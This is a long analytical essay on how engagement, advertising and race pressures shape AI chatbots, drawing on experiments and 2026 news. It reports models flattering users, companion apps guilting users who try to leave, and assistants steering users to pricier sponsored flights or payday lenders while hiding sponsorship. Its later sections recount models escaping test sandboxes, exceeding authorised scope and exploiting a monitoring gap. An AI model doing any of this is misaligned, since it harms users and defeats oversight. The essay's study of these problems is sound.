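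The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Where a task had a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot came closer to it. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to increase polarisation. The likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things people had not thought of.

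The more sycophantic chatbot, for which the figure was 77%, had almost no effect on polarisation, so the extra flattery removed nearly all of the ordinary chatbot's benefit without leaving people further apart than having no chatbot. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know how it compares with no chatbot, but to judge the developer's choice of objective, we need to compare it with another version the developer could have released. In the model of the firm's choice, too, a product could be well worth having and still be the wrong design. The extra flattery may also have done harm that is harder to see. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did while improving their accuracy by less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

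This result and that of Cheng and colleagues can both be right. People have much less pride at stake when deciding how to invest a few dollars than when describing a fight with a sister. The economists say that flattery may do more damage where identity or ego is involved. They describe work by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, where ordinary chatbots had no effect on people's attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. They also cite recent evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias in a classic reasoning task. Polarisation is also only one kind of harm, and researchers can't learn much about dependence from a conversation of under four minutes.

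### How much flattery the market rewards

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though that difference was only marginally significant. They were more than five percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot based on the newer GPT-5.2 than one based on GPT-4o. On this evidence, a developer would gain more customers by improving the model than by making it more flattering.

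The experiments compared different levels of sycophancy, however. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that avoided sycophancy, and people preferred the sycophantic one. The economists compared a somewhat sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one, and people slightly preferred the milder version. Both results make sense if most people like some validation but get tired of too much. A developer would then have a reason to increase flattery until users start to tire of it, but no reason to go further.

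This would also help explain what companies now sell. The economists sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the extreme version. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but too little to distinguish from chance. Even if the rise is real, at that rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the extreme version.

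This is some evidence against the idea that competition is making general-purpose models increasingly flattering. But the comparison covers only each model's first reply to questions about economic decisions. It leaves out dedicated companion apps and would probably miss a version that a company withdrew within days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. In OpenAI's own test, real users returned to that update more often, which counts against concluding from the experiment that extra flattery never helps a company commercially.

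Which users want affirmation may also matter more than what users prefer on average. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, an analysis of about 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025, found that constant praise irritated many users, but that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and some of these people may have benefited from the affirmation. Still, a developer would most want to know whether approval is a good guide to welfare for users like these, who differ a great deal from someone dividing three dollars in an online experiment.

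### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps sell the relationship itself, so a user who leaves is a more direct loss to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how companion chatbots reply when a user tries to end the conversation. A language model played the user and exchanged four messages with a chatbot, then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and checked them by hand for emotional manipulation.

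The tactics fell into six types. In some replies, the chatbot implied that it would be hurt if the user left. In others, it pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Each of these gives the user a reason to send another message, which would count as a success under a metric based on conversation length.

The behaviour alone doesn't establish the developer's objective. A chatbot trained on novels and film scripts could learn clinging farewells from the characters in them, even if no metric rewarded it for them. Testing whether the metric is responsible would require comparing versions of the same chatbot trained with and without it, much as Irvine and colleagues did for conversation length. An audit with a simulated user also measures only the chatbot's behaviour, not its effect on people. But developers can use such an audit to check their own products,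 and a company that saw these replies and kept them would find it hard to claim ignorance.

In a small study, *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed real people for longer than any of these experiments did. They interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into personal matters. One could not remember how the shift began and noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

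Many of them worried about dependence, one-sided validation or privacy but kept using the chatbot. This resembles what Allcott and colleagues found for social media, where people foresaw much of their overuse but failed to resist it. Participants also said they continued because they had nowhere else to go. One could not afford $200 for therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. For them, the chatbot could be better than nothing and still be harmful compared with a better design.

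Vecchione and colleagues had few participants and no comparison group, so they can't show that the chatbots caused any harm. They cite 2026 work by Ibrahim and colleagues that links longer exposure to sycophantic AI with declining satisfaction in people's interactions with others. Another 2026 paper they cite found that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. If so, a developer could end up with a flattering product by pursuing warmth, which many users sincerely ask for.

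### Where the chain of evidence breaks

To show that a commercial objective harmed people, researchers would ideally train a chatbot on real users' engagement, observe how its behaviour changed, and then follow what happened to those users. None of these experiments does all three. Irvine and colleagues used a commercial metric with real users but did not look for harm. Williams and colleagues found plenty of harm, but their users were simulated. Cheng and colleagues measured how a deliberately sycophantic chatbot affected people, so their results do not depend on how a developer's chatbot might become sycophantic.

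Experiments support the argument fairly well up to the point of harm. Developers can raise engagement by selecting replies that increase it, and people say they will return to a chatbot that takes their side. Training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, at least in simulation. It is far less certain how much harm follows, partly because the best experiment on decisions found a benefit on average.

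An average can conceal the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose that 2% of the participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, or about 30 people, were susceptible, and that the chatbot pushed their choices one standard deviation further apart. The average would shift by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the statistical margin on the main result, so the experiment could not have detected it. The 2% comes from the design of a simulation and is not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. But ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and 2% of them would be 18 million people. A developer could search its own logs for susceptible users, which an outside researcher with 1,510 volunteers mostly cannot do.

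## Revenue as the objective: advertising and sponsored answers

A chatbot company that depends on returning users has to please them, even if only with flattery. Advertising adds a third party, the advertiser, who pays the company and wants the user to notice or buy its product. All three can gain, as when someone planning a dinner party sees an ad for a meal kit and likes it. Their interests conflict when the assistant could have suggested something cheaper or better.

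Suppose a booking assistant can recommend a $600 flight or a similar one for $1,350, and the airline selling the more expensive flight pays the booking company a 10% commission. If the traveller buys that flight on the assistant's advice, the company earns $135 and the traveller spends an extra $750. The company has no commercial reason to consider the traveller's loss unless the traveller finds out and goes elsewhere.

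### Four ways advertising can affect an assistant

The company can place an ad beside the answer, as search engines do. If the ad is clearly labeled, users can recognize it and ignore it. Payment can also affect the answer itself by changing which products the assistant names or how favorably it describes them. This is much harder to notice because the user never learns what the assistant left out.

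When a chatbot's developer uses conversations to target ads, the user sees the ad but may not know which remark prompted it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* gives the example of someone comparing project management software who mentions running a small agency and not wanting to pay for guest accounts. A company that offers free guest access could advertise that feature, and the user might be grateful. The same technique would be more worrying if the remark were about debt or loneliness.

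Longer conversations create more places to put ads, so the company has a reason to prolong them. Users can't tell from their own chats whether a follow-up question is meant to help them or to make room for another ad, and only the company's own tests would show which it is.

The strength of each pressure depends on what advertisers pay for. A company that charges per view gains from keeping people talking, while one that charges per click or sale gains more from persuading them to buy.

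### ChatGPT's ads from February to December 2026

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI seems to have changed course after internal documents projected that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers and would always be separate from them and clearly labelled. It also promised that advertisers would not see conversations and that users could turn off personalisation. The company said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it put users' trust ahead of revenue.

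OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with American adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. It did not allow ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, or in accounts it believed belonged to under-18s. Free users could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer daily messages.

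By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, the ads were running in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only about 60,000 of those advertisers were active, by an estimate in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, and OpenAI had first predicted $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year. It had probably earned much less than that, since the $1 billion is a yearly rate, not money already received.

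By August, most ad campaigns were priced per click or used bidding aimed at outcomes, which shifts the incentive from keeping people talking toward getting them to buy. The first ads sat in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. By October, according to AdExchanger, the box was gone and the label was off to one side. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

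In November, ChatGPT began showing ads while users waited for it to generate an image. One user reported a pet food ad in a conversation unrelated to pets, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). These ads create advertising space without lengthening the conversation, but they give OpenAI a small reason not to shorten the wait. Advertisers can now also sponsor their own chatbots inside ChatGPT, which at least makes it clear that the chatbot represents the advertiser.

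OpenAI says that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers. According to the company, one system writes the answer while another, with its own models and code, looks for an ad to put below it, and the choice of ad doesn't feed back into the answer. Search Engine Journal notes that this is the company's own description, not independent evidence. The ad system also writes a short introduction connecting the ad to the conversation, so even if the separation holds, a language model is already writing sales copy for individual users outside the answer.

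Users might also reasonably care about what influences product recommendations that are not ads. OpenAI's documentation used to say that ChatGPT selected products independently and that partnerships did not influence the results. AdExchanger reported in *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* that in November 2026 the company replaced this with a statement that the results are not ads and a pointer to how it selects them. The new wording would allow partnerships to affect recommendations, but it does not show that they do.

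### Hitzig's argument about later versions

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

Hitzig does not think ads are immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried about later versions. Once a company depends on advertising revenue, she argued, it has "strong incentives to override its own rules". The temptation is unusually great at OpenAI because people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly in the belief that it had no ulterior agenda. She feared advertising built on these conversations could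 manipulate people in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

Hitzig cited Facebook as a precedent. It promised early users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that Google's search ads have become more intrusive over the years. Hitzig also thought OpenAI's principles might already be eroding, given reports that it optimised ChatGPT for daily use.

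OpenAI has responded publicly by promising that its answers will always remain independent and by arguing that this is in its own interest. The argument is that people use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks because they trust it, so selling its answers would damage the product. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that people tolerate the current ads, but trust would also stay high if payment influenced the answers and nobody noticed.

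So far, Hitzig's prediction has held up better for OpenAI's rules than for ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has made the labels less prominent and withdrawn its assurance about partnerships, but no public evidence shows that a payment has changed what ChatGPT tells anyone. If a payment does change an answer, OpenAI will struggle to call the harm unforeseen, because one of its own researchers publicly described how it would happen.

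### What rivals have decided

Anthropic says it will never run ads on its chatbot, Claude. It also released a commercial criticising OpenAI's decision to run ads, and Altman objected to its description of them as a "betrayal", according to BusinessGhana's *AI safety leader says world is in peril*. This promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and that Anthropic makes its money differently.

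Google added ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Amazon has gone further towards selling influence over the answer. AdExchanger describes its "Conversational Briefs" as a product that lets brands pay to affect relevant AI search results.

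### Models told to favour a sponsor

Outsiders can't easily find out whether payments affect a commercial assistant's answers, but they can assign a model a sponsor and test how it responds. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models from seven families act as assistants for a flight-booking company. The company's instructions to the model, given in the system prompt, encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not require it to.

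In the first task, a traveller asked for a recommendation and the model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second task, the traveller asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they left out prices in 21% of cases on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

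| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the price when raising a sponsored alternative | Hid the sponsorship when raising one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, but it was the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Grok showed the opposite pattern. A company that tested for only one of these faults could easily miss the other.

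Models recommended the sponsored flight to richer travellers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. The richer travellers got nothing extra for the expense, though one could argue that they mind it less. Some models also promoted products likely to do harm. When a predatory loan was relevant to a user's question, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored lender 71% of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% of trials, noticeably less than the original results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. But GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 promoted payday lenders to users in financial distress in all 200 trials. The prompt for this task included an instruction to promote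 the sponsors, and the scoring counted any mention of a lender as promotion, although a check of 30 replies suggested that few mentions were negative.

The replication also gives a reason to be cautious about the concealment figures. Both teams used a language model to judge the replies. Maier and colleagues at first measured a concealment rate of only 3%, because their judge counted the word "sponsoring" in a model's private reasoning as disclosure to the user. After they fixed this, the average for open-weight models was 72%.

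Users can reduce sponsored flight recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues tested this, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Asking for a table works well when the alternatives differ mainly in price. It helps less when someone in debt doesn't know that a payday loan is the wrong kind of product to compare.

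### Whether people notice, and whether it works

Wu and colleagues did not test whether travellers would have followed the advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone picking at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

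| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

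Putting sponsored books first made little difference, which supports OpenAI's view that an ad beside the answer is fairly harmless. Persuasion by the chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, from 26.8% to 61.2%. The labels reduced this only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. The increase gives a rough idea of what a company could gain by letting advertisers influence what the chatbot says, and Hitzig worries about that temptation.

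The experiment shows less about harm, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. In a real market, the sponsors might be the companies with the highest prices, as in the flight experiment, and the same persuasion would then cost people money.

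### Why compliance counts as success

When a booking company hinted that it preferred to sell sponsored flights, Grok acted on the hint 83% of the time. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it was directly aligned with the company. Claude 4.5 Opus acted on the hint 28% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this kind of reluctance "moral override", because the model puts the user's interests ahead of the company's suggestion.

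Ordinary quality checks might not detect a problem with ads in a model's replies. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. But under the duty of loyalty that Lange (2026) defends in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, steering users towards a worse product would be a failure no matter how well the model did it.

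When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in almost every version of the test, frequently at rates above 90%. A company that sincerely wanted to protect its customers would not have got what it asked for from these two models, so the problem here is control of the model rather than the company's goals.

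### Free access, subscriptions and usage fees

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it pays for access for people who can't or won't buy a subscription. This argument is serious because many users would lose a useful service if ChatGPT cost even $8 a month. More than 1.2 billion people used it each week by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Hitzig accepts that advertising can help keep AI from becoming a privilege of the rich, since the most expensive plans for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month.

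The defence works best for labelled ads beside the answer. If advertisers' payments decide what the assistant recommends, users still pay for the service, but less visibly. The traveller who spent an extra $750 on a flight could have used that money to buy the Go plan for more than seven years. The people who most need a free chatbot may also be the people payday lenders most want to reach.

Ads also don't yet pay for much. In August, OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and was earning from ads at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar a year per user. The figure would be higher if it counted only people who see ads. But to make much difference to losses as large as OpenAI projected, advertising would have to bring in many times more, either from more viewers or from more valuable ads.

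Hitzig argues that AI companies don't have to choose between running ads and excluding people who can't pay. She suggests that businesses that use AI for valuable work could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else's access, much as American telecom companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers. If a company runs ads, she would give an independent board binding authority over how it uses conversations, or put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative.

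Other ways of charging for AI create their own incentives to encourage overuse:

| What the company charges for | How it earns more | Overuse that this can reward | What limits the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each ad viewed | More ads shown | Longer and more frequent conversations | Users who get tired of it and leave |
| Each click on an ad or resulting sale | More purchases | Unnecessary or overpriced purchases | Users who notice and stop trusting the advice |
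| A monthly subscription | Fewer cancellations | Attachment that makes the product hard to give up | Each extra message costs the company money |
| The amount of computing used | More and longer tasks | Long answers and unnecessary steps | Customers who see the bill |

A flat subscription gives a company no direct reason to prolong a conversation, since a subscriber pays the same for a quick answer as for hours of talk, though subscribers who talk for hours may be less likely to cancel. Usage fees reward length more directly. A programmer who pays for an AI agent's work can see the total cost but may not know whether the agent needed forty steps or could have finished in ten.

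Subscribers and business customers can stop paying for a bad product, which free users can't do. Advertising also creates a conflict that subscriptions and business sales mostly lack, because someone other than the user pays to bring about a particular answer or purchase. OpenAI earns money from all three, so its incentives can differ between two people using the same chatbot.

Paying customers avoid this conflict only as long as the company keeps advertisers out of what they pay for. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI added "dots", an assistant that acts without being asked and can make purchases in the United States, to every account on its ad-free Plus plan. A spokesperson said in Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* that the company doesn't use information from dots to target ads, and that it wants to get the ordinary service right before it considers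 how ads might appear there. Users can watch what the assistant is working on, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight the assistant gives to price, reviews and other signals, so a subscriber would find it very hard to spot a payment that changed those weights.

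## Speed as the objective: release races and the cost of waiting

A company that wants an early release raises the chance of harm to other people when it cuts testing short or starts a new training run before fixing the problems in the last one. It gains nothing from its model's faults and would prefer the model to be safe, whereas a company that wants returning users or advertising revenue can gain from the harmful behaviour itself, such as flattery or a biased recommendation.

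Suppose another week of testing would delay a launch that earns $50 million a week, and would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, that week prevents $100 million of damage. If the company would have to pay for only a fifth of any damage, testing saves it $20 million on average, less than the $50 million it loses by waiting, so it launches. Most likely, nothing goes wrong and the people who skipped the extra week look sensible. Under the three-way test, they foresaw and tolerated the risk, even though they did not foresee any particular accident.

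A company with no rivals would face the same choice. Rivals make it harder, because a company that waits a week may lose its customers as well as that week's revenue.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
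- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

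Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both start at complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, which is worth 0.01. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by 0.01, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, and the other team has the same incentive to cut. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At s = 0.5, the gain from another such cut has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss, so both teams stop there.

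The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by taking extra risk, and safety falls to 0.2. In general, s in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows them all |
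| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More teams generally make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ). In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

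More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when its lead is small, and almost none when it is barely ahead.

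The model leaves out everyone except the competing teams, so they would choose the same safety levels even if a disaster also hurt a billion other people. It also assumes a single race in which each team chooses its safety level once, whereas companies release several AI models a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

### Why firms may underinvest in safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a single prize. Firms in most industries have reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues argue that these reasons are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not know either. Much of the harm can fall on people who never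 bought the product. A company also can't pay more in damages than it can afford, so it has too little reason to worry about the largest accidents.

Drug companies also compete to be first, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised minimum safety standards to a level most people accept. They concede that their argument depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage. In some markets, the second company does better because it can learn from the first one's mistakes.

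Whether a company is careful depends partly on whether it expects its rivals to be. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 8. Being careful is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. A fine of 3 for carelessness would lower that threshold to one-sixth.

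Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, all of which appear in this example. One is trust, meaning a higher estimated chance that the rival will be careful. The other four are changes to the payoffs: more to gain if both are careful, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from being careless alone, and more to lose if both are careless.

They also recommend openness, because a company that reveals its intentions and actions gives others a reason to trust it. This is consistent with the race model. A company that learns its rival is testing properly can do the same with less risk of falling behind, but one that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

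### Shorter tests and a weaker pledge

The best-known reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI denied that it was sacrificing safety. Shorter testing isn't always worse, since companies can automate a lot of it. But if executives set the launch date first, testers have to finish by then, even if the tests need more time.

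Evidence about Anthropic from the same period is weaker. A magazine profile of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, excerpted on Readwise, describes the company sprinting to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet as competitors rushed out their own models. This is evidence of pressure, but it does not show that anyone cut a test short.

Anthropic publicly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing its development.

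Amodei had described the problem a month earlier, in an essay that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Amodei wrote that the intensity of the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that legislation was the only solution. He has also argued that if careful developers stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

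This argument is reasonable because a careful company that drops out may leave the race to less careful ones. But any company in a close race could make the same argument, including one with much worse safeguards. The new policy also resembles the leading team's strategy in the race model, where care depends on the size of the lead. The old pledge was useful to other companies because it did not depend on what they did. Without it, they have less reason to expect Anthropic to be careful when the race is close, which is when its care would matter most.

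### What the companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both took several precautions in 2026 that slowed them down. Under the model, two companies with almost no lead over each other would take very few, so the actual race is more complicated than the model.

OpenAI's pauses followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a closed test of their hacking abilities and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026) explains that some of the test's tasks were deliberately impossible and the models searched for answers. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed after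 11 days, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. In August, after its models had breached outside organisations during tests, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he said no security incident had prompted the delay.

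| Step | Did it follow an incident? | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | None reported | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes | Two weeks, and about 20% more computing to monitor its strongest models |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Yes | Several weeks for that training |
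| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | Yes | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No, but it did badly in internal tests | A public release planned for October |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining from November to January | No | At least six weeks |

No company made any of these steps conditional on a rival doing the same. OpenAI says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found more in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.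 OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic risked about half of a typical lead. The delay probably set the company back less than that, because smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

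Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic kept shipping products. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The delay probably happened, but outsiders can't tell how much it cost.

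### The calls for everyone to slow down

Employees made a public appeal before their chief executives did. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by staff of the leading AI companies, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Executives can see from the list that many of the people they need to build their models are worried about the pace, though the list itself doesn't slow any training run.

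In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the employees' statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack would have been far worse with more capable agents. His first step was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. Anthropic committed to this alone. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

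Anthropic promised to let people monitor it regardless of what its rivals did, but most of the slowing down still depended on others. Its June proposal that the leading labs slow down or pause together had also come with strict limits. Tech Trenches called the proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay too but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" and describes a hostile response from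 China, where the Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold the country back.

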